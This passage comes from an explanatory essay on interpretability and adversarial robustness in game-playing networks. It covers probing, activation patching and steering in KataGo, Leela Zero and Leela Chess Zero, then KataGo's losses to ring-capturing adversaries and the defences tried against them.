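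This result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, but double counting could still explain it, because a transformer can also learn to add up counts along a group if that works in nearly every game. The type of network seems to affect how often the failure occurs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares a purely convolutional ten-block network with a ten-block network that includes three transformer blocks. Each network played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% of the time against the mixed network.

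Both of these networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and a convolutional network trained this way still lost most of its rings. This suggests that self-play, which Tseng and colleagues name as a likely remaining cause after ruling out convolution, is not necessary for the failure. These networks were small, however, so some of the losses may reflect general weakness. Large endangered rings almost never occur in either human games or self-play games.

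Wu now describes the cause more tentatively. In an interview published by Go Magic, he says that people are "not entirely sure why" networks make this mistake. He mentions another rule of thumb that fails on loops. Players usually judge an eye to be false, meaning that it will not keep the group alive, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but in a looped group two such eyes can be real. On its own, this rule would lead a network to rate a living ring as dead, whereas KataGo rated doomed rings as safe.

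The double-counting hypothesis therefore remains unproven. The most direct test would be to trace a count of liberties or eyes from layer to layer around a ring, and none of these studies did that.

### Ownership and ladders in KataGo

For some concepts, a successful probe of KataGo would prove little even if it were right about rings. AlphaZero trained only to predict moves and results, but KataGo also trains to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, this adds the following term to the loss:

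$$-w_o\sum_{l}\sum_{p}o(l,p)\,\log\hat{o}(l,p)$$

For each point $l$ and player $p$, $o(l,p)$ is 1 if that player ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is $\hat{o}(l,p)$, and $w_o$ is the term's weight. Wu added this term because the result of a game gives very little information about where a player went wrong. If a program loses after misjudging one corner, the ownership of the points shows which corner it was.

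Who owns the points under a group at the end of the game usually shows whether the group survived, so a probe for "this group will survive" would find something very close to what KataGo's designers trained it to output. That training makes KataGo's failure with rings more striking, because whenever an opponent captured a ring in training, the ownership term gave feedback on the very stones the network had misjudged. A shortage of such cases explains the failure better than a lack of feedback would.

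KataGo's input includes a map of the stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder. A probe that detects ladders in the activations may only be reading a copy of this map that the layers have passed along. The right baseline would be a probe on the full input, including the map, because a probe given only the stones would make the network's contribution look larger than it is.

Comparing two networks on the same concept can be more informative. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes adding a small output to each of its networks and training only that output to predict whether a stone escapes from a ladder. This probe was right in 59% of cases for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. Both networks had learned from the same games, so the difference most likely comes from what their layers compute.

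The same study shows that training a network directly on ownership does not guarantee that its output matches the concept in every case. Both networks had an ownership output, with $1$ for Black and $-1$ for White. On the rings in Wang and colleagues' games, its mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. An output of 0 for every stone, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's output therefore strongly favoured the wrong player on many of the rings. The mixed network's error was much lower, but still no better than that of a constant output of 0.

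## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A variable could match the human concept in every position and still have no effect on the moves. A probe would not reveal this because it only reads the network.

### How readable information can be idle

Suppose that two numbers in one layer, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are both 1 when the side to move can capture the opponent's queen and 0 when it can't. Suppose also that the later layers score the capture by

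$$\text{score}=4z_1+0\cdot z_2$$

A probe that reads $z_2$ will be right in every position, yet setting $z_2$ to 0 would never change a move. Testing more positions won't reveal this, because the two numbers always agree in them. To detect it, someone has to change the numbers inside the network so that they differ.

Real networks can carry information they don't use, for several reasons. Training penalises bad predictions, so it does little to remove information that doesn't make predictions worse. The policy head and the value head share their layers, and a quantity that helps one may be irrelevant to the other. Layers also copy information forward. Leela Zero, the Go program, has channels that hold the positions of each player's stones throughout the network, so a probe could read simple facts about the stones from a late layer even if nothing there depends on them.

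### Removing, replacing and steering activations

The simplest way to test whether a network uses some part of its activity is ablation, in which a researcher sets an activation or a connection to zero and sees how the output changes. Activation patching replaces activity instead of removing it. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" position and on a slightly altered, "corrupted" one, then copies part of the activity from the corrupted run into the clean run and lets the remaining layers compute the output. The output changes if the copied part held information that differs between the two positions and the network needed it.

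Chess studies usually measure the change as a reduction in log odds. If the correct move has probability $p$ before the edit and $p'$ after it, the reduction is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

A reduction of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, or from 5% to about 1%.

Steering adds a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations:

$$\mathbf{z}'=\mathbf{z}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A probe reads a concept along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the network's activations. If the network uses what the probe reads, then adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to those activations, with $\alpha$ positive, should make it play as though the concept applied. The Othello-GPT experiments were based on the same reasoning.

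The main hazard is that any of these edits can push the network into a state it never enters in normal play. If an activation normally lies between 5 and 6, setting it to 0 is as extreme as setting it to 11. Patching a single square mixes activity from two boards. That square's activity may reflect a bishop that the other squares' activity does not, a combination that perhaps no legal position would produce. If the network then plays a worse move, the cause may be general damage rather than the change to the variable being tested. A large edit can also make the variable affect the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal play. Both effects make a variable look more important than it is. A variable can also look less important than it is, because another part of the network may compensate for its removal.

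Researchers can reduce these risks by comparing the edit with an equally large one elsewhere, choosing corrupted positions very close to the clean ones, and checking that the edited network still plays sensibly in other respects.

### Hex boards that test a single pattern

Researchers can also test whether a network uses a concept without changing its activations, by building positions in which the result depends on that concept. Lovering and colleagues did this in Hex, where two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Stones never move or leave the board.

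Lovering and colleagues chose nine concepts that people teach to new players. Most are patterns that guarantee a connection even against perfect defence. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones can be joined through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. Others are larger patterns for the middle of the board, patterns that connect a stone to an edge, and two that concern ladders. The remaining concepts are "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and "captured" cells, which one player can make dead.

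For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards of 9 by 9 cells, scattering enemy stones at random around the pattern. Boards without the pattern had similar numbers of stones, but the stones that would have formed it were placed at random. A probe's selectivity is how far its accuracy exceeds the shuffled-board baseline, so 95% accuracy on real boards and 75% on shuffled ones gives 20 percentage points.

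The ladder patterns show why the subtraction is needed. Probes detected them easily but with low selectivity, perhaps because ladders run along the edges and so occur in few configurations. A probe can learn a short list of configurations even from scrambled boards.

Selectivity was high for patterns that already connected to the player's edges and slightly lower for patterns that would matter only later. Lovering and colleagues built 100 more boards for each pattern to test whether the agent could use it. They joined the pattern to the agent's edges and gave the opponent a nearly complete chain, so whoever got through the disputed region would win. For example, if the opponent played in one of a bridge's two cells, the agent had to play in the other or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win.

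Lovering and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for this result. On all of these boards, the winning move also interrupts a chain that the opponent is about to finish, so an agent with a general rule for blocking might pass without recognising bridges. They point out that the pass rates differ slightly between patterns. But a general rule could also work better on some shapes than on others, so the differences don't show which explanation is right.

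Dead and captured cells needed another kind of test, because the agent should leave them empty. Lovering and colleagues let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it did so. At the end of training, it still wasted moves in about 25% of these tests, and the probes for these concepts also performed worse than the others. They suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move when the game is already decided. If so, these failures are weak evidence about whether it could recognise a dead cell when that mattered.

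The study shows that patterns can be decoded from one agent and that the agent can win with them, but it doesn't connect the two. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that errors in recognising a concept on a particular board lead to errors in using it there. A first step would be to compare the errors board by board. If the probe were wrong on 10 boards out of 100 and the agent lost on 10, the two sets would share about one board if the errors were unrelated. If the agent relied on the variable that the probe reads, the two sets should largely overlap.

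Another reason for caution is that the agent's results on the constructed boards began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. So for a time, presumably because of its tree search, the agent was winning with patterns that the probes could barely read.

### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence that a chess network uses information a probe can read concerns the moves it will play later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero and a different program from Leela Zero. The study used only the engine's policy network, which reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit the activations for one square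 at a time.

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should have some representation of the rook landing on h4 before it plays the knight move, and that representation should affect its choice.

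The dataset started as 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. Removing those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong left about 22,500. The results therefore concern positions where looking ahead is likely to help and where the network succeeded.

For the patching experiment, they generated many small random changes to each position and kept one that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. This keeps the two boards similar and focuses the test on whatever Leela has that the weaker network lacks. They then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, replacing the activity on the third move's target square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take it from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging of 61 other squares in each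 puzzle, and the average reduction for these was only 0.55. If patching only did general damage, one would expect other squares to matter about as much.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route the information takes. Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting the weight for that pair to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

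Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Some, for example, link squares a knight's move apart. The researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. This should hide the consequences of that move from the rest of the network. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, changed little.

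Given the first move's target square, a probe predicted the third move's target square in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. So a probe can read the third move in these positions, and the edits show that the network's choice of first move depends on information stored on the third move's target square.

But the layer-12 connection had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so the network must often work by other means. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about ordinary, quiet positions, and they do not know what algorithm the network follows.

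### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a follow-up study, tested the same network for look-ahead over more moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes also predicted the seventh move's square better than they did from a random network, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz suggests that this is close to the network's limit.

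The mechanism depends on the pattern of squares the three moves land on. When the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player then moves elsewhere, the layer-12 head from the earlier study matters a lot. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more, and when all three land on different squares, no single head stands out. The layer-12 head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head matters more in lines that don't. But the same heads seem to matter for a given pattern whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later, so the network has not learned an entirely separate rule for each depth. We would expect these results from a network that is partly general and partly a patchwork of special cases.

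Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play per position. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but not if it had settled on one before looking ahead.

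Cruz also found information that probes can read but the network may not use. Probes could recover the squares of the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they were distinct from the squares of the player's own moves. The replies may still influence the network's choice through a more spread-out route that patching one square at a time misses, or the network may represent them without using them. Cruz doesn't claim to know which, and also says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

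### A single channel for ladders in Leela Zero

Researchers have done something similar with the ladder, a traditional human concept in Go. A ladder fails if the defender already has a stone in its path, called a ladder breaker, so anyone who starts a ladder has to look across the board for one. KataGo's input includes whether a ladder works, but Leela Zero's network has to compute this from only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is.

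Researchers generated 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. Without one, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%, and with one it gave 3.4%. They then copied activity from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one, and scored each edit by how much of the difference it reproduced:

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

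The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers scored 79.9%, which means the typical probability fell from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel scored 15.7%. The edit changes 1,805 numbers, a 19-by-19 grid in each of the five layers, and makes the network treat a working ladder almost as though it were broken. The new values come from a real board with a breaker, so they are at least values the channel takes in ordinary use.

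Channel 118 also distinguishes the two boards very early. Information in this network can cross at most two points of the board per layer, so in one of the examples, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the ladder. The channel's values for the two boards had diverged sharply by about the fourth layer.

So Leela Zero depends heavily on a judgement about ladders that a probe can read, at least for simple ladders. The researchers used artificial boards on which the breaker was a single stone, and they studied only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. The network handles all four directions about equally well but has separate mechanisms for them. It appears to have learned four versions of a rule that a person would learn once and apply in every direction, so showing that it uses one version is not evidence about the other three.

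The same researchers tested another claim about the network's internals without editing any activations, which avoids the risk of creating a state that no board could produce. They worked out from the policy head's weights that activity in the third row from the bottom should make the network more likely to pass. They then built a position that would produce this activity and tested it in all four rotations. The rotations are equivalent under the rules of Go, but the network assigned passing two to three times as much probability in the predicted orientation as in the others.

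### Winning moves that the network drops

A network can also compute a good answer, be influenced by it, and still play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Using the logit lens, they computed what the policy head would output if all the layers after a given one contributed nothing. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer's policy chose the winning move but the final policy did not.

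The logit lens is itself a drastic edit, because the network never normally skips its later layers. Sandmann and colleagues checked it by having the policies read from different layers play each other. Strength rose fairly steadily, from about 350 Elo at the input to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at the layer before last and 2,268 for the full network. The intermediate policies are therefore meaningful, but much weaker than the full network's. The last layer drops some winning moves but overall makes the network far stronger.

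The researchers selected the forgotten puzzles with the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that they kept puzzles in which the final output was wrong. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played, so that it could at least finish the line. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68.3% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead.

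Look-ahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles much as it does elsewhere. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and patching the third move's target square still has an unusually large effect. Cutting the single layer-12 connection reduces the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, roughly as in the original study. In one example, a mate in two, cutting it lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network would have played a different move either way, but look-ahead was still affecting the correct move's probability.

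It is less certain that look-ahead produced the intermediate solutions. Early layers tend to favour captures and checks, and most of the solutions are captures or checks, so some layers will find the right move without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the layer before last ranked the correct move first. Cutting the layer-12 connection removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the same head's strongest other connection. Cutting both the layer-12 connection and the corresponding one in a layer-13 head, which partly backs up the first head, raised the figure to 44.4%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. The experiment is good evidence that the network found a substantial share of the forgotten solutions by looking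 ahead, but it doesn't show how many of the rest were lucky guesses.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the policy chose. Both positions come one move after the puzzle position, so the comparison doesn't show that the network had already found the correct move. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the average for a win is 75.6%.

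Its low estimate in the puzzle position is also consistent with what the policy would do there. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each move:

$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

Here $\pi(m\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for move $m$ in position $s$, and $V(s_m)$ is the value of the resulting position for the same player. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average policy probability of 16.9%.

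### Steering the network towards risk

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the winning moves. To measure it, they used the hand-written concepts from Stockfish 8 that McGrath and colleagues had probed for, but looked at what each layer's policy would do to a concept instead of whether the layer encodes it. For a concept $c$ and the policy $\pi_\ell$ read from layer $\ell$, the expected change is

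$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

In general play, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then looked for the direction in the activations that most changes the full network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They averaged this direction over 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines. At the second-to-last layer, they shifted the activations on every square in the opposite direction by half the activations' average length. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, raising the score from 88.6% to about 92.5%. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had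 played no part in choosing the edit.

A change half the average length of the activations is large, so there is a real risk that it puts the network into unnatural states. Reassuringly, the network lost only about 1.5% of the puzzles it could already solve. Random directions also raised the score on the general set much less.

A more serious question is what the steering changed. The direction was chosen for its effect on the moves, so the effect is unsurprising. When researchers steer along a probe's direction, they choose it for what it encodes, which leaves its effect on the output open. Puzzles also reward aggression, so any push towards aggression might solve more of them, whether or not earlier layers had found a solution that later layers overrode. The edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, and in those cases it can't have been recovering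 an earlier answer.

Sandmann and colleagues reply that simply preferring checks, captures or sacrifices explains only part of the benefit, because most of the safety-related concepts worked better than their association with such moves would predict. The researchers also steered the network at layer 2 and followed the correct move through the later layers. In the puzzles that steering recovered, about three quarters of the improvement came in the final layer, as if the edit had mainly weakened the override. Together with the late shift towards caution, this makes the explanation plausible but doesn't identify the mechanism. The researchers ran their causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

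### What search changes

All these results are for the policy network without search. When Sandmann and colleagues switched the search on, the engine recovered most of the forgotten solutions. They compared the normal engine with one whose policy they read from the second-to-last layer.

| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved by the normal engine | Solved with the earlier layer's policy |
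|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer's bias toward cautious moves slows the engine's search for the winning move but rarely prevents the engine from finding it. The search succeeds because the value head evaluates the resulting position accurately once the search tries the correct move.

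Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that produces the policy's training targets. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably never came up. The search missed the solution in only 49 of the forgotten puzzles, mostly because the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost.

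Those 49 puzzles resemble KataGo's trouble with rings, which persisted even with millions of visits per move. Search can make up for a policy that undervalues a good move, but it can do little when the network also misjudges the positions that the move leads to. Search therefore mostly corrects the chess network's dropped solutions, but KataGo's failures with rings are faults of the whole system.

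### Present, influential and decisive

Whether a network uses a variable needs more than a yes-or-no answer, because a variable can be present, influential, or decisive. It is present if a probe can read it from the activations better than from a suitable baseline. It is influential if changing it changes the probabilities the network gives to moves. It is decisive in a position if changing it would change the move the system plays.

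The opponent's replies in Cruz's puzzles are present, but nobody has shown that they are influential. Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles is influential but not decisive, at least until the search begins. A variable can be decisive in one position but not in another. If the correct chess move has a probability of 50%, reducing its log odds by 1.5 will often make another move the top choice, but if it has a probability of 5%, the same reduction doesn't change the move played.

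For most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues decoded from AlphaZero, the published evidence shows only that they are present in the network. Robust understanding also requires the system to act on the concept. The variable that encodes it doesn't have to determine every move, since good players often have a better reason to do something else. But when the concept determines the right move, as a threatened ring often does, the variable should determine what the system plays.

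The forgotten puzzles also make a bad move weaker evidence that a network lacks a concept. In some of these positions, Leela's policy network found a mate in two and then chose a safer move. Anyone who saw only its moves would conclude that it had missed the mate. This lends some support to the idea, suggested by Beckmann and Queloz's work, that a cruder mechanism in KataGo overrides a sound assessment of rings. KataGo's confident evaluations make this less likely, but they cannot rule it out because, like Leela's moves, they come from the end of the network.

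## Whether failures in rare positions count against the concept

A player can know more than its moves reveal, as Leela's abandoned mates suggest. Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its competence and what it does its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges researchers to draw this distinction for machines too. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, because she knows the verb. Someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because he lacks the knowledge. KataGo's lost rings could reflect either a slip or a lack of knowledge.

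### Why a lost ring might be only a lapse

Every player of a game as large as Go has weaknesses, and KataGo's fixed weights let an opponent exploit the same one repeatedly. A 97% win rate may therefore reflect a single weakness in a small set of positions that the adversary reaches in almost every game.

People make persistent errors too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Most people see the illusion every time, even when they know about it, but nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept of length.

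Firestone adds that a comparison between two kinds of mind has to allow for their different limitations. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared for measurably longer, as if surprised. They apparently knew that unsupported things fall, so babies may drop their favourite toys only because of poor motor control.

KataGo's games against the adversary don't allow a fair comparison with human players. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. No opponent has trained for a million games against a frozen copy of a human player, so we don't know what odd habits it would find.

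Sceptics may also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. Amateurs often lose large groups. In an All Things Go podcast conversation, published in edited form by Go Magic, Wu says that people misjudge some looped groups at first, because the groups survive with two eyes that both look false.

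### What a person could do in KataGo's place

Sceptics answer that a slip of the tongue doesn't recur in game after game. KataGo keeps losing rings of stones while rating its chances above 99%, even with millions of visits per move and in positions that an amateur could rescue. The illusion shows that repetition and confidence prove little by themselves, so sceptics have to rely mainly on the amount of search and on the fact that an amateur could rescue the position.

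Tseng and colleagues make the comparison with amateurs more exact by defining "human robustness". In their definition, an observer who knows everything about a game may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a set of opponents if this person, without hindsight, would never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. A human-robust program may still have flaws, as long as ordinary players share them. It also doesn't matter how long the adversary searched for a flaw, which removes much of the unfairness in the original contest.

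None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets this standard. In the ring positions they illustrate, the person only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. That group has few liberties and no defense. The word "intentionally" excludes some beginners who would save the ring by luck, because they habitually rush to capture stones that are already dead. This habit usually wastes moves, and Tseng and colleagues don't count it because it would disappear as the beginner improved.

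The definition still gives the person a small advantage. If someone asks her to take over at a particular moment, she can guess that something important is happening, while KataGo gets no such hint. A researcher could correct for this by also asking her to take over in ordinary positions. The adversary's novice-level rank on KGS is some evidence from games without hints, but it doesn't show how often its opponents had to rescue a ring.

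### Removing the obstacle

If a performance limit is hiding a competence, removing the limit should reveal it. Firestone gives an example in which removing a limit revealed no such competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

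The obvious limit on a game program is time, which researchers can relax by allowing more search. Tseng and colleagues measure how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as its search visits increase, and compare this with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat their own copies, even though the adversaries lose to novices and the copies are superhuman.

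But KataGo's search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network that misjudged the ring, so it lacks an independent check like the ruler a person can use when she suspects an optical illusion. Failure after heavy search therefore rules out haste as the explanation, but not an error throughout the network's evaluations.

Another kind of evidence is how far the improvement spreads when a player is trained on positions it gets wrong. If the player has a general concept of a group's safety and one local fault prevents its use on rings, correcting the fault in a few positions should help with rings of every kind. If it has only a collection of special cases, each correction should help mainly with positions like those it trained on. Training would improve the player in both cases, so improvement alone doesn't show that it has the general concept.

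### KataGo's own repair

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written ring positions. He estimates that large endangered rings arise in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, so this change should have raised their number by at least 80%. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring.

The training worked well against the adversary that had prompted it. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that a network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary (94.1%) without search. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them around the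 middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

Moving the ring is informative because the rules of capture are the same everywhere on the board. The repair partly carried over to the new location, since the undefended KataGo lost 97% of its games at the same search setting, but not enough to protect the ring there.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks. One adversary beat a December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that the earlier training had left fewer ways to attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. This drop was faster than the one after the first repair, so the earlier training may have made the new positions easier to learn.

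The next adversary used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 network, winning 75% of games at 4,096 visits. It could also beat older networks that had never faced it, so the weakness probably predated the repair.

### Three defences and their costs

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: starting games from ring positions, having KataGo and an adversary take turns adapting to each other over nine rounds, and using a vision transformer. In the nine rounds, about 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

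The table gives their main results. The last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary with that used to train the program it attacked. The adversary's figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it was built from.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
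| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
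| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, original adversary | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, adapted adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The nine rounds gave partial protection. With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents were otherwise very weak. The separately trained adversary, which had never played against the intermediate versions, soon found another way to capture rings. Its method worked against moderate search but largely failed at 4,096 visits.

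The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from. Tseng and colleagues had switched off several features of KataGo's normal self-play to simplify the experiment, so the ring training may not explain all of the drop in strength.

The adapted adversary won 78% of its games against the vision transformer, but it took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer, which had trained for a relatively short time. A program can always win half its games against an equal copy of itself, so an attack counts as low-compute only if it takes much less compute than training the program did. The win rate therefore shows that the transformer loses games an ordinary player could save, but not that it can be exploited with little compute. The original adversary's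 few wins are also evidence of a weakness, because it had never trained against a transformer, and the transformer misjudges ring positions even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

### A missing concept or a concept with costly exceptions

These results could mean that KataGo never learned the concept of a group's safety and plays well using rules of thumb that happen to work on ordinary groups. They could also mean that it learned the concept with exceptions, which training can remove only one kind at a time and with considerable effort.

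The repairs did not carry over to other versions of the position. This favours the sceptical description, since a general concept should apply wherever the ring lies and whatever small group is inside it.

Other evidence favours saying that KataGo has the concept, with exceptions. The first repair generalized well enough to cut a retrained adversary's win rate by about half, and the second took effect faster. Wu says in the podcast that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. A program with no grasp of group safety is unlikely to have improved so much from so few additional games.

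Wu also gives a reason to expect many exceptions. When two groups race to capture each other, the result can depend on their liberties, the size of their eyes, which liberties they share, and whether a third group is involved. Even professionals find some races difficult after a lifetime of study. Self-play explores ordinary races fairly well but almost never produces races with a ring, so an adversary only has to find one of many neglected combinations. This explains why KataGo needs many examples, but not why it fails in ring positions that people find simple. Wu says that people can often understand the key idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

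A slow learner may know something perfectly well once she has learned it, so needing more examples does not in itself show a lack of competence. What matters is KataGo's competence after training. If the exceptions were limited in number, successful attacks should eventually become harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, the project's own summary, reports that attacking the defended programs did take more computing power than attacking the undefended one.

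The computation needed for each further attack on KataGo's main series of networks, however, doesn't suggest that the exceptions were running out. Starting from the original adversary, the attack on the May 2023 network took about 1,155 more GPU-days (a GPU-day here is one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for a day). Further training from there took 1,098 GPU-days for the attack on the December network and only 293 for the larger ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that an inefficient training schedule made the December attack use more computation than necessary, so these figures don't prove that KataGo was becoming easier to beat.

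The description with exceptions fits the whole record better, provided that the concept in question is the safety of ordinary groups, which KataGo plainly tracks. But KataGo seems never to have learned that a group's safety follows the same rules whatever its shape, which is part of the human concept. Calling the failures mere lapses therefore doesn't defend the claim of robust understanding, because they continue after more search and after direct training on the kind of position where they occur.

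A fairer contest might still change the result. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting programs keep learning while an opponent tries to exploit them, as a person can after a surprising loss. They also suggest training programs against a varied population of opponents, which might let them discover rings without outside help. Either method could produce a program whose defences generalise to new attacks, and it would then be wrong to treat KataGo's failure as typical of all game-playing networks.

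### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when the network used 512 visits per move, well above the 64 at which they estimate it becomes superhuman. Training the attack took only 6% as much compute as training the network.

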